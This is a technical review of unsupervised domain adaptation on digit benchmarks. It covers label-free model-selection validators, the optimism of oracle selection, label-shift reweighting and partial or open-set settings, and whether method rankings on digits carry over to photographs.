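*Information maximisation* uses only the predictions on target images. With $p_i$ for the class probabilities of image $i$ and $H$ for entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are, the score is

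$$\text{IM} = H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i p_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i H(p_i)$$

The score is high if the network is confident about each image and uses all the classes about equally. For ten digits the maximum is $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$. A network that confidently calls everything a 1 scores 0, whereas it would get a perfect score on confidence alone. But a network that confidently swaps all the 3s and 8s can still score 2.30 on a balanced target. On a target with unequal classes, the score also favours models that predict the wrong class proportions.

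*Soft neighbourhood density* (SND) comes from Saito, Kim and colleagues, in *Tune it the Right Way*. They argue that a good model places target images of the same class close together. They compute the similarity $S_{ij}$ between the outputs for each pair of target images, and convert each image's similarities to probabilities:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\exp(S_{ij}/0.05)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(S_{ik}/0.05)}$$

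The score is the average entropy of these probabilities, which is high when each image has many close neighbours. A collapsed model, which gives the same output for every target image, therefore gets the highest possible score. With 2,000 target digits in ten tight, well-separated clusters of 200, each image has 199 close neighbours and the score is about $\ln 199 \approx 5.3$. If the model collapses, the score rises to $\ln 1{,}999 \approx 7.6$. Saito, Kim and colleagues are aware of this and recommend checking that the model still performs well on the source. That check can miss a collapse, because a network can classify every source digit correctly and still give one answer for the whole target.

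### How much accuracy goes without the oracle?

Musgrave and colleagues tested three of these validators on a large pool of models from 15 adaptation methods. The validator had to choose the method, the settings and the checkpoint. For MNIST to MNIST-M, the chosen models had these accuracies in per cent:

| Validator | Choosing from all models | Choosing from models with high source accuracy | Choosing by target labels |
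|---|---|---|---|
| Information maximisation | 54.1 | 54.1 | 95.2 |
| DEV | 10.0 | 67.0 | 95.3 |
| SND | 10.0 | 10.0 | 93.4 |

A network that gives every digit the same label gets 10.0% accuracy. Without the source-accuracy filter, all three validators chose models that did worse than the source-only model, which had no adaptation and scored 57.7% on a separate set of MNIST-M images. With the filter, only DEV chose a model that beat the source-only model, gaining about 9 of a possible 38 points. Even that result depended slightly on target labels, because Musgrave and colleagues set the filter's threshold by looking at the models with the best target accuracy.

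Information maximisation lost less on photographs. Over the six shifts of Office-31, a set of pictures of office objects, its choices from all models were on average 12 points less accurate than the oracle's. DEV lost 15 points with the filter. Without it, the models DEV chose were only 3.2% accurate, as were those SND chose with or without the filter. Choosing the adaptation method in advance helped, and with the filter some pairs of method and validator lost only one to three points. But the loss often varied widely between shifts, and a user cannot know which kind of shift they have.

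You and colleagues had much better results with DEV. They applied it to G2A, the method of Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, on three digit shifts:

| Shift | Chosen by source error | Chosen by DEV | Chosen by target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 92.0 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| USPS to MNIST | 85.9 | 92.5 | 93.0 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 77.6 | 93.2 | 93.5 |

The paper's table reverses the headings of the first two shifts. This is probably a mistake, because the table lists G2A's original 95.3% under USPS to MNIST, but that score is for MNIST to USPS.

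On MNIST to USPS, choosing models with DEV lost only a tenth of a point, while choosing them by source error lost five points. That five-point loss is larger than the gaps between most methods in the published tables for this pair, so a difference in validators alone could reverse their order.

The contrast with the MNIST-M result probably arises because the two studies chose among different candidate models. You et al. chose among five learning rates and some values of two loss weights, all for one method that works well on digits. Musgrave et al. chose from a pool that included many failed models from many methods. A validator picks the model with the highest score, so one failed model with a misleadingly high score can ruin the choice. A wider search can therefore lower the validator's result even though it raises the oracle's.

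A validator that works on photographs may fail on digits. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) compared validators on a million checkpoints. Source accuracy did best on average for six of the ten adaptation methods, but it did poorly when adapting from MNIST to MNIST-M. The best validator for that task was the nuclear norm of the predictions, which, like information maximisation, rewards confident and varied predictions.

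### Gains when both models are chosen fairly

The oracle also helps the source-only model, so how researchers choose the baseline matters too. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) measured this over 21 shifts, including MNIST to MNIST-M, with six adaptation methods and 15 validators. The validator that did best on average clusters the target images and measures how well the clusters agree with the predicted classes. Its scores allow three different calculations of the adaptation gain.

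| How the adapted model is chosen | How the source-only model is chosen | Adapted | Source-only | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target labels | Target labels | 69.9 | 65.6 | 4.3 |
| Best validator | Source accuracy | 66.3 | 63.5 | 2.8 |
| Target labels | Source accuracy | 69.9 | 63.5 | 6.4 |

The last row compares a model chosen with target labels to one chosen without them, and the gain it shows is more than twice what a user could get. Even 2.8 points is slightly optimistic, because Ericsson and colleagues picked the best of 15 validators after seeing the results, and had already picked the best-performing version of each.

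Ericsson and colleagues also found that 25% of the checkpoints adapted with gradient reversal, and 15% of those adapted with MCD, beat the source-only model. Picking a checkpoint at random from either method would therefore usually give a worse classifier than not adapting at all. They do not report the digit shift separately.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) compares adaptation methods on images, text, tables and brain signals, and reports results for MNIST and USPS separately. It chooses settings with label-free validators on one part of the data and measures accuracy on another. Averaged over both directions of transfer, accuracy is 85% for the network trained only on source data, 93% for the best adapted networks, and 98% for a network trained with target labels.

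A separate table gives results for each direction. The source-only model scores 94% in one direction and 76% in the other. The 94% is presumably for MNIST to USPS, which is the easier direction in most other studies. In that direction, DeepCORAL, which matches the variances and correlations of the two domains' features, scores 97%, and gradient reversal scores 94%. In the other direction, they score 89% and 88%. DeepCORAL's three-point gain from MNIST to USPS without target labels agrees well with the two to three points that French and colleagues found over their stronger baselines.

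These digit results come from a single split of the data. Lalou and colleagues also chose a validator for each method using target accuracy averaged over all their real datasets, so the choice used some label information.

Across all of Lalou and colleagues' datasets, the correlation between a validator's score and target accuracy was 0.71 for reverse validation, 0.56 for importance weighting, and 0.06 or less for DEV and SND. Even the better two are unreliable for a single decision, because models with a nearly perfect score had accuracies from 50% to 100%. Lalou and colleagues did not use reverse validation on the deep networks because training everything twice would have taken too long.

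Recent studies of medical images find similar losses. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven shifts between collections of brain scans or chest X-rays. Using target labels to choose among all methods and checkpoints gave an average accuracy of 90.8%, while the best single validator, a version of DEV, gave 81.5%. The paper's own approach uses every validator to select one checkpoint from each method, averages the predictions of the selected models, and keeps the checkpoint that agrees most with that average. This approach reached 84.5%.

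Part of the remaining gap may be luck, as in the 20-checkpoint example. Each brain collection has only about 390 to 560 people, the oracle had over a thousand checkpoints available, and Xiong and colleagues kept no separate target images for a final test. The 90.8% figure would probably be lower on new patients.

### What an oracle score can support

Researchers who use the oracle can argue that training a good model and finding it are separate problems. On this view, an oracle score shows what a method could achieve if someone invented a better validator. Musgrave and colleagues criticise the practice but accept the oracle as a research tool for finding the highest accuracy a method can reach.

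The oracle result is most informative when a method fails. From MNIST to MNIST-M, training the network to make confident predictions on the target reached 56.4% with the oracle, which uses target labels to choose the model. This was slightly below the source-only model, so a better validator could not have made the method beat that baseline on this pair, at least within the settings that Musgrave and colleagues tried.

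A high oracle score supports the claim that at least one trained model works well on the target. *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, a follow-up study by Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (August 2026), found such a model in all eleven medical shifts it tested, where the best adapted checkpoint always beat the best source-only one. But the checkpoints selected by the best validator for each shift scored an average of 6.4 points below the oracle, even though that validator was itself picked with target labels.

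To compare potential fairly, every method and the source-only model must get the same number of attempts, and the images used for choosing must be separate from those used for the final score. Otherwise the method with the most settings to try has an advantage unrelated to adaptation. An oracle score does not show what a user will gain, because the user might end up with a different checkpoint.

There is fairly good evidence that a user could get most of the benefit of domain adaptation on MNIST to USPS without USPS labels. French and colleagues reached 98% accuracy, and they chose which training epoch's model to use without those labels. Some of their other settings came from a parameter search, so someone starting from scratch might do somewhat worse.

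A user could also label a few target images and use them to choose a model. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) uses a separate validation set to choose its settings, and cites earlier work in which researchers labelled 300 target images for this purpose. The organisers of VisDA, an adaptation competition, instead supplied a separate labelled domain for tuning. Musgrave and colleagues object that anyone with target labels should train on them, and that the problem is then no longer unsupervised.

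It is fair to object that a result is not unsupervised if target labels were used to choose the model, but a few labels can prevent the worst choices. With 30 labelled MNIST-M digits, a collapsed model would get about 3 right, the model chosen by information maximisation about 16, and the best model 28 or 29. Choosing between two models that are both near 95% is harder. Even with 300 labels, the standard error of each score is 1.3 points, which is more than the difference between many published methods. In the August study, using a small number of target labels brought results closer to the oracle's but did not match them.

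## What happens when the two sets differ in their classes or class proportions?

Adversarial adaptation loses much of its benefit when digits that are common in the target are rare in the source. When some digits are missing from the target, it can do worse than no adaptation. This weakness mostly doesn't show up in the standard test from MNIST to USPS, because both sets contain the same ten digits in roughly similar proportions. When researchers removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, the gain from gradient reversal on USPS fell from 12 points to 3. Giving the scarce digits more weight during training restored the gain.

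### How closely do the classes match?

The table gives each digit's share of the training images, in per cent.

| Digit | MNIST | USPS | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 16.4 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 13.8 | 18.9 |
| 2 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 3 | 10.2 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 9.0 | 7.6 | 9.4 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| 7 | 10.4 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 9.8 | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 8.8 | 6.4 |

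The most common digit is 1.2 times as frequent as the rarest in MNIST, 2.2 times in USPS and 3.0 times in SVHN. SVHN has many ones and twos, probably because house numbers start at 1 and short streets never reach the higher numbers.

Other small benchmarks have matching classes only because researchers edited them. CIFAR-10 and STL, two sets of small photographs, each have ten classes, but CIFAR-10 has frogs where STL has monkeys. French and colleagues removed both classes, which left nine shared classes and 10% fewer images in each set. That edit requires knowing which classes the target contains. A user with a CIFAR-10 classifier and unlabelled STL photographs would have to look through the photographs to discover that some show monkeys, and then decide what to do with them.

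### Why exact alignment causes errors

Suppose half of the source images are 3s and half are 8s, while 10% of the target images are 3s and 90% are 8s. Suppose also that an adversarial method achieves both of its aims, so the classifier makes no mistakes on the source and the features have exactly the same distribution in both domains.

1. The classifier is always right on the source, so it labels 50% of source images as 8.
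2. The target features have the same distribution, so it also labels 50% of target images as 8.
3. But 90% of target images are 8s, so it must label at least 40% of the target wrongly.

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (Wu, Kaushik and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for any two classes, alignment forces a target error of at least $|\rho_S - \rho_T|$, where $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ are the shares of one class in the source and target. A source-only model could still classify every 3 and 8 correctly in both domains, because nothing forces it to predict each digit in the same proportion in both.

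The argument extends to ten digits and to classifiers that make some mistakes on the source. With exactly aligned features, the classifier predicts each digit $y$ for the same share $r(y)$ of images in both domains. Its source error is then at least $\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |r(y) - p_S(y)|$ and its target error at least $\frac{1}{2}\sum_y |r(y) - p_T(y)|$. Adding the two gives

$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_y \left| p_S(y) - p_T(y) \right|$$

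For the proportions in the table, the right-hand side is 9.1% for MNIST and USPS and 14.4% for MNIST and SVHN. A method that aligned MNIST and USPS exactly and made no errors on MNIST could therefore reach at most 90.9% accuracy on USPS. Many published methods score between 95% and 98%, which is possible only because their features do not match exactly.

Zhao and colleagues prove a limit that also covers partial alignment:

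$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_Y - d_Z\right)^2$$

Here $d_Y$ is the distance between the class proportions of the two domains, and $d_Z$ is the distance between their feature distributions. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The limit applies when $d_Y \ge d_Z$. As training aligns the features, $d_Z$ shrinks and the minimum error rises. The limit also holds for methods such as ADDA that use a separate encoder for each domain. However, it is quite loose. With full alignment, it gives a minimum error of 7% for the 3s and 8s, compared with 40% from the direct argument, and less than 0.5% for MNIST and USPS.

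### Removing zeros to fours from the source

If unequal class proportions cause the errors, adversarial training should do more damage when the proportions are more unequal. Zhao and colleagues tested this with two altered versions of MNIST to USPS. In one, they removed 70% of the digits 0 through 4 from MNIST and left USPS unchanged. In the other, they kept only zeros and ones in both sets and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. By the formula above, exact alignment would cause an error of at least 34% in the first case and 33% in the second.

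In both cases, the accuracy of gradient reversal on USPS declined during training, and more steeply than with the original sets. Having less labelled data after removing images does not readily explain this continued decline, because the images were removed before training started.

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues repeated the first change in both directions and tested a correction for it. They kept 30% of the source images of digits 0 to 4 and left the target unchanged. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. CDAN is the variant of gradient reversal that also uses the predicted classes.

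| Model | MNIST to USPS, original | MNIST to USPS, reduced | USPS to MNIST, original | USPS to MNIST, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 79.0 | 76.0 | 75.3 | 75.3 |
| Gradient reversal | 90.7 | 79.0 | 95.7 | 87.5 |
| Gradient reversal, estimated weights | 93.3 | 91.8 | 96.5 | 93.3 |
| Gradient reversal, true weights | 93.7 | 92.5 | 96.8 | 96.4 |
| CDAN | 94.2 | 84.9 | 97.3 | 91.6 |
| CDAN, estimated weights | 94.4 | 93.4 | 97.5 | 93.0 |

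The missing digits barely affect the source-only model, which loses 3 points in one direction and none in the other. Gradient reversal loses 12 points from MNIST to USPS and 8 from USPS to MNIST. The correction recovers most of that loss, and it adds 2.6 points on USPS even with the original MNIST set. That gain is larger than the gap between many published scores, so the ordinary benchmark contains enough label shift to affect the ranking of methods.

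All of these figures are the highest test accuracy reached during training, which amounts to using target labels to choose the checkpoint. This probably inflates the results for plain gradient reversal most, because its accuracy on the reduced sets gets worse after a few epochs. A user who trained to the end would get lower accuracy than the figure in the table.

### Reweighting the classes

The correction weights each source image of class $y$ by $w_y = p_T(y)/p_S(y)$. If 8s are 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source, each source 8 counts 1.8 times in the domain classifier's loss. The adversarial training then compares the target with a source reweighted to the same class proportions, so matching the feature distributions no longer requires giving any 8 the features of a 3.

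A user does not know $p_T(y)$ but can estimate the weights from the classifier's own mistakes. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source images that belong to class $j$ and that the classifier labels $i$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of target images that it labels $i$. If the classifier confuses the digits in the same way in both domains, then

$$\mu_i = \sum_j C_{ij}\, w_j$$

Suppose the classifier gets 90% of the source 3s and 90% of the source 8s right, and labels 18% of the target as 3 and 82% as 8. With equal numbers of 3s and 8s in the source, the equations are

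$$0.45\,w_3 + 0.05\,w_8 = 0.18, \qquad 0.05\,w_3 + 0.45\,w_8 = 0.82$$

The solution is $w_3 = 0.2$ and $w_8 = 1.8$, so the target contains 10% 3s and 90% 8s. Counting the predictions would have given an estimate of 18% 3s.

Tachet des Combes and colleagues recompute the weights after every epoch and average them with the previous ones. Solving the equations directly can give unstable or negative weights, so they look for the non-negative weights that best fit the equations. They also weight the classification loss so that every source class counts equally.

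Nearly all of the benefit comes from weighting the domain loss. With the true weights, weighting only the classification loss raises accuracy on the reduced sets, averaged over both directions, from 83.2% to 84.5%. Weighting only the domain loss raises it to 94.4%, and weighting both raises it to 94.5%. This is stronger evidence for the theory than the falling training curves, because only the proportions being matched change, while the images, network and number of training steps stay the same.

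The result also held for other class proportions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues drew 50 random sets of proportions, keeping between 10% and 100% of each digit's images, and applied each set once to MNIST and once to USPS, which gave 100 tasks. Weighted gradient reversal beat the plain version in all 100, by 6.6 points on average, and its advantage grew with the difference between the two datasets' class proportions. Weighted CDAN beat plain CDAN in 94 of the tasks, by 2.3 points on average.

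### Which digits go wrong?

Adaptation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on some digits. The next table shows the percentage of each MNIST digit's images that the models classified correctly in one run, using as the source the reduced USPS set, which underrepresents digits 0 to 4.

| MNIST digit | Source-only | Gradient reversal | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.9 | 95.8 | 97.3 |
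| 1 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 97.7 |
| 2 | 93.3 | 89.8 | 96.3 |
| 3 | 68.5 | 63.3 | 87.7 |
| 4 | 97.2 | 78.2 | 96.9 |
| 5 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 95.8 |
| 6 | 69.1 | 91.7 | 95.8 |
| 7 | 73.5 | 94.1 | 82.1 |
| 8 | 64.4 | 95.2 | 95.7 |
| 9 | 17.6 | 92.4 | 93.5 |
| All images | 74.5 | 86.7 | 94.4 |

Gradient reversal improves the overall score by 12 points but makes the classifier worse on 1s, 2s, 3s and 4s. The adapted classifier labels 26% of the 3s as 5, 18% of the 4s as 9 and 16% of the 1s as 8. In each case it mistakes a digit that is rarer in the source than in the target for a similar-looking digit that is more common in the source, as expected from the argument about exact alignment.

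The damage does not extend to zeros, because they are so common in USPS that even after the cut their share of the source is close to their share of MNIST.

The weighted version does well on every digit except 7, where accuracy drops from 94% to 82% because the classifier mislabels many 7s as 9s. The estimated weight for 7 was 0.55, but the true weight was 0.70, so 7s were underrepresented in the weighted training data relative to the target. With the true weights, accuracy on 7s is 93%.

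### A penalty for unequal predictions

Self-ensembling has no domain classifier, but unequal class proportions can still bias its predictions. French and colleagues suggest that it came to label most SVHN house numbers as 1 because the consistency loss reinforced the most common digit more often than the others. A network that labels every image as 1 would be correct on about 19% of SVHN.

Their penalty for uneven predictions works on one batch of target images at a time. With $m_j$ for the average probability that the network gives to digit $j$ over the batch, it is

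$$L_{\text{balance}} = -\sum_{j=0}^{9} \left[ 0.1 \ln m_j + 0.9 \ln (1 - m_j) \right]$$

The penalty is lowest when every $m_j$ is 0.1. Its weight in the total loss is only 0.005, and this shrinks further when few images pass the confidence threshold. It made training stable but did not give good accuracy on its own.

SVHN is not balanced, so a perfect classifier would also pay a penalty there. Working it out from the class shares in the table shows why this does little harm:

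- Perfect predictions on SVHN would cost about 0.07 more than the minimum.
- A network that puts 99% of its probability on 1 and spreads the rest evenly would cost about 7.0 more, a hundred times as much.
- On a target with 90% ones and equal numbers of the other digits, perfect predictions would cost about 3.0 more than the minimum.

In the last case, the loss pushes a correct classifier towards wrong answers. French and colleagues note that the loss is likely to hurt performance on targets with a large class imbalance, but they do not test it on such a target.

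Replacing the 0.1 with an estimate of each digit's true share would probably work poorly when the penalty is most needed. The confusion-matrix method of estimating those shares relies on the model making similar mistakes in both domains, and a model trained on MNIST misclassifies about three in four house numbers.

### Targets with missing digits

In *partial* domain adaptation, the target contains only some of the source's classes. This is an extreme case of label shift, in which every missing class has a weight of 0. If the source has equal numbers of all ten digits and the target has only five of them, exact alignment puts at least half of the target images in the wrong class.

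Wu and colleagues propose to relax the alignment instead of estimating weights. They require only that the target's feature density is nowhere more than $1+\beta$ times the source's:

$$\frac{p_T(z)}{p_S(z)} \le 1 + \beta \quad \text{for every feature vector } z$$

Target features must fall where there are source features, but some source features may have no match in the target. For the 3s and 8s, the 8s need a target-to-source ratio of $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$, so $\beta$ must be at least 0.8. If half the digits are missing from the target and the rest are equally common, $\beta$ must be at least 1.

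One way to implement this is to sort each batch of source images by the domain classifier's score for being a target image, and to use only the top $1/(1+\beta)$ of them in the domain loss, which is a fifth of the batch when $\beta = 4$. Ideally, source images of digits missing from the target set fall below the cutoff and have no effect on that loss.

Wu and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial points with classes split 50–50 in the source and 10–90 in the target. Gradient reversal scored 59.1%, just under the theoretical maximum of 60%, while the source-only model scored 89.4%. The sorting method scored 99.9%, even with $\beta = 0.5$, which should have been too small.

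The digit tests used the sample sizes of the sampled protocol, a balanced source, and a target limited to either digits 0–4 or digits 5–9. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, with $\beta = 4$ for the sorting method.

| Shift | Target digits | Source-only | Gradient reversal | Sorting method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | 0–4 | 74.3 | 50.0 | 81.0 |
| MNIST to USPS | 5–9 | 59.5 | 28.2 | 60.8 |
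| MNIST to USPS | 0–9 | 66.7 | 78.5 | 82.0 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–4 | 69.4 | 57.6 | 83.5 |
| USPS to MNIST | 5–9 | 30.3 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| USPS to MNIST | 0–9 | 49.4 | 81.9 | 75.6 |

From MNIST to USPS, gradient reversal raises accuracy by 12 points when all the digits are present but lowers it by 24 to 31 points when half are missing. When half are missing, a user who chose the method for its score on the standard test would get much higher accuracy with no adaptation.

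The choice of missing digits matters almost as much as the choice of method. Every model does worse on 5–9 than on 0–4, by 39 points for the source-only model from USPS to MNIST. The ranking of the methods also changes. From MNIST to USPS, the sorting method gains 7 points on 0–4 but only about 1 on 5–9, with a standard deviation of 7.5. Another version, which modifies the domain loss itself and uses $\beta = 1$, gains 8 points on 5–9, reaching 67.5%, but falls below the source-only model on 0–4.

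These experiments cover two of the 252 ways to choose five digits out of ten. Splitting the digits in numerical order also separates 3 from 5 and 4 from 9, the pairs that gradient reversal confused most in the table of individual digits. Each remaining digit may then resemble a missing one, making it easy for the encoder to match the two by mistake. An average over many random splits would be more informative than either result alone.

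$\beta$ is also hard to choose, because the smallest safe value depends on the target's class proportions, which the user does not know, and a large value reduces the benefit of alignment. Wu and colleagues found no clear pattern among values that were large enough, and suggest 2 or 4. With all ten digits present, the sorting method at $\beta = 4$ beats gradient reversal from MNIST to USPS but loses to it by 6 points from USPS to MNIST.

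### Targets with new digits

In *open-set* adaptation, the target also contains classes that the source lacks, and the model should label them as unknown. Reweighting the source images cannot help, because it cannot add a missing digit. In *universal* adaptation, each domain may have classes of its own.

If alignment gives the source and target features exactly the same distribution, new digits in the target can't be detected from those features. Suppose 20% of the target images are 9s and the source has none. Any rule that rejects 20% of the target based on the features also rejects 20% of the source, where every image belongs to a known class. The encoder has given the 9s features like those of known digits, most likely 4s and 7s.

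*On Label Shift in Domain Adaptation via Wasserstein Distance* (2021) compares these settings for SVHN to MNIST. It measures label shift by how much one set of class proportions must change to match the other, and finds a larger shift in the partial, open-set and universal settings than when the classes are identical. In a further experiment, target accuracy gradually fell as the features of the two domains became more alike, while source accuracy levelled off. These results agree with the theory, but a measure of class proportions does not show how many new digits a classifier would detect.

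Open-set scores also depend heavily on how researchers average them. Suppose half of the target images show digits 0–4, in equal numbers, and the other half show new digits. A model that labels every image "unknown" gets 50% of the images right. So does a model that classifies the known digits perfectly but never predicts "unknown". If the score is instead the average accuracy over six classes (the five known digits and "unknown"), the first model gets 17% and the second gets 83%. An open-set result therefore needs separate accuracies for known and unknown images, as well as a list of the digits held out.

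### Label shift beyond digits

The same weakness appears on photographs. Tachet des Combes and colleagues repeated their test on VisDA, where the source is rendered 3D models and the target is real photographs, and on two image sets of office and household objects. They again kept only 30% of the source images for half of the classes. The table gives gains over the source-only model in percentage points, averaged over the shifts in each benchmark.

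| Benchmark | Gradient reversal, original | Gradient reversal, reduced | Estimated weights, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16.0 | 7.6 | 16.9 |
| VisDA | 13.5 | 3.8 | 11.2 |
| Office-31 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 6.9 |
| Office-Home | 3.2 | 0.5 | 6.3 |

When class proportions differ, plain gradient reversal loses almost all of its gain on the two office benchmarks. Digit benchmarks are a fair guide to this problem in other images, provided that researchers first unbalance the digit classes.

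*RLSbench* (2023) tests adaptation methods under "relaxed label shift", in which the class proportions change and the images within a class may change too. Its results are less favourable to the specialised corrections. Popular adaptation methods often beat the source-only model when the class proportions stay the same, but do worse than it when the proportions change severely. Methods designed for this problem also often failed to beat the source-only model. One of them was IW-CDANN, an importance-weighted adversarial method like those of Tachet des Combes and colleagues.

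A simpler correction worked better in *RLSbench*, and it can be added to any adaptation method. During training, it samples the source so that all classes are equally common, and does the same for the target using predicted labels. After training, it adjusts the classifier's predictions to match an estimate of the target's true proportions. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of 3s and 8s might give an unclear digit a 60% chance of being a 3. If only 10% of target digits are 3s and the rest are 8s, the adjusted odds are $0.6 \times 0.1$ to $0.4 \times 0.9$, so the chance of a 3 falls to 14%. With this correction, several general-purpose methods improved significantly on the source-only model, including an adversarial method and one that only recomputes the batch normalisation statistics.

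The two sets of results on importance weighting are hard to reconcile fully. Some of the difference may come from model selection, since the gains in the table above are based on the best test accuracy reached during training. The weight estimates also depend on the classifier making similar mistakes in both domains, which is more plausible for two sets of centred white digits than for most other data.

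## Do results on digits predict results on other images?

A method's rank on digits poorly predicts its rank on photographs. When Musgrave and colleagues gave 22 adaptation methods the same amount of tuning, the two best on pictures of everyday objects came 15th and 16th on digits, and the best on digits came last on one set of object pictures. Results also vary from one digit pair to another. Self-ensembling scores 98% from MNIST to USPS, but no more than 37.5% from MNIST to SVHN without augmentation designed for that pair. The same method later won a large competition on photographs, though only after many changes.

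### Twenty-two methods on three benchmarks

Musgrave and colleagues ran each method on MNIST to MNIST-M, the six shifts of Office-31, and the twelve shifts of Office-Home, which contains artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs of 65 kinds of object. For each method and shift, they chose the best settings by oracle validation and averaged five runs with those settings.

Four of the methods matter most here:

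- MCC penalises the network for dividing its probability between classes that it tends to confuse.
- BNM rewards predictions on a batch of target images for being confident and varied, as measured by their nuclear norm.
- STAR is a variant of MCD that draws its classifiers at random from a learned distribution.
- DANN is the gradient reversal method of Ganin and Lempitsky.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with each method's rank in brackets. Tied methods share the average of their ranks. The last two columns give $d^2$, the squared difference between a method's rank on digits and its rank on each object set.

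| Method | MNIST-M | Office-31 | Office-Home | $d^2$, Office-31 | $d^2$, Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 95.0 (1) | 79.1 (21) | 56.2 (22) | 400 | 441 |
| MCD | 94.3 (2) | 84.3 (16) | 61.9 (19) | 196 | 289 |
| DANN | 93.8 (3) | 86.7 (3) | 65.7 (10) | 0 | 49 |
| VADA | 93.0 (4) | 85.5 (9) | 62.2 (17) | 25 | 169 |
| CDAN | 88.1 (5) | 85.3 (11) | 66.0 (8) | 36 | 9 |
| ADDA | 84.9 (6) | 76.2 (22) | 59.7 (20) | 256 | 196 |
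| DC | 84.6 (7) | 84.6 (15) | 63.9 (13) | 64 | 36 |
| SymNets | 82.3 (8) | 83.1 (18) | 56.5 (21) | 100 | 169 |
| SWD | 80.2 (9) | 81.9 (20) | 62.3 (16) | 121 | 49 |
| GVB | 74.4 (10) | 86.5 (4.5) | 67.7 (3) | 30.25 | 49 |
| MMD | 72.4 (11) | 85.1 (12) | 65.0 (11) | 1 | 0 |
| CORAL | 69.6 (12) | 83.2 (17) | 63.2 (15) | 25 | 9 |
| ATDOC | 66.8 (13) | 84.9 (14) | 65.8 (9) | 1 | 16 |
| JMMD | 64.8 (14) | 85.5 (9) | 64.6 (12) | 25 | 4 |
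| MCC | 63.1 (15) | 87.9 (1) | 69.8 (1) | 196 | 196 |
| BNM | 63.0 (16) | 87.1 (2) | 68.6 (2) | 196 | 196 |
| ITL | 61.0 (17) | 86.5 (4.5) | 66.9 (5) | 156.25 | 144 |
| AFN | 60.9 (18) | 85.0 (13) | 63.7 (14) | 25 | 16 |
| IM | 60.7 (19) | 86.3 (6) | 67.1 (4) | 169 | 225 |
| RTN | 58.6 (20) | 85.5 (9) | 66.5 (7) | 121 | 169 |
| BSP | 58.4 (21) | 82.5 (19) | 62.1 (18) | 4 | 9 |
| MinEnt | 56.4 (22) | 85.8 (7) | 66.7 (6) | 225 | 256 |
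| Sum | | | | 2,372.5 | 2,696 |

Spearman's rank correlation turns these sums into a number between 1, for identical rankings, and −1, for exactly reversed ones. With $n = 22$ methods,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

$$\rho_{\text{Office-31}} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2{,}372.5}{10{,}626} \approx -0.34, \qquad \rho_{\text{Office-Home}} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2{,}696}{10{,}626} \approx -0.52$$

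Methods that do well on MNIST-M tend to do worse on both object sets. Results on the two object sets are strongly correlated with each other (0.88).

The source-only model scores 57.7% on MNIST-M and 62.6% on Office-Home. Nine methods exceed 80% on MNIST-M, and six of them do worse than the source-only model on Office-Home. A researcher who picked STAR for its 37-point gain on digits would lose 6 points on Office-Home. DANN is a safer choice because it beats the source-only model on all three benchmarks, though by only 3 points on Office-Home.

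It is less certain that the correlations are negative than that they are not usefully positive. If the rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.52 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as far as −0.34 about 12% of the time. These percentages assume that the methods are independent, but STAR and SWD, for example, both build on MCD. Musgrave and colleagues also tested six combinations of DANN with another method, and a version of DANN that attaches the domain classifier to the class probabilities. Including these seven changes the correlations to 0.12 for Office-31 and −0.12 for Office-Home.

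Some digit scores also vary widely between runs. The standard deviation for SymNets on MNIST-M is 24.7 points, so its eighth-place ranking is unreliable. Excluding SymNets only changes the correlation with Office-Home from −0.52 to −0.50.

### Why would the ranking change?

Adding DANN to MCC raises accuracy on MNIST-M from 63.1% to 94.3% but barely changes it on Office-Home, from 69.8% to 69.6%. Methods that match the features of the two domains, which MCC alone does not do, seem to have an advantage on MNIST-M.

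MCC, BNM, IM and MinEnt all work by making predictions on target images more confident, and all but MinEnt also favour variety in some way. They rank 15th, 16th, 19th and 22nd on digits, but 1st, 2nd, 4th and 6th on Office-Home. The networks may explain the difference. For the object sets, Musgrave and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's many kinds of photograph, which probably already places similar objects close together. Making its predictions more confident then tends to give a group of similar images the same, mostly correct, label. The digit network is a small LeNet trained only on MNIST digits, which have plain black backgrounds. That training doesn't teach it to group MNIST-M digits by class, so making its predictions more confident may just reinforce its mistakes.

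The experiment can't confirm this explanation because it changes both the images and the network. Running the same methods on MNIST-M with a pretrained network would help separate their effects.

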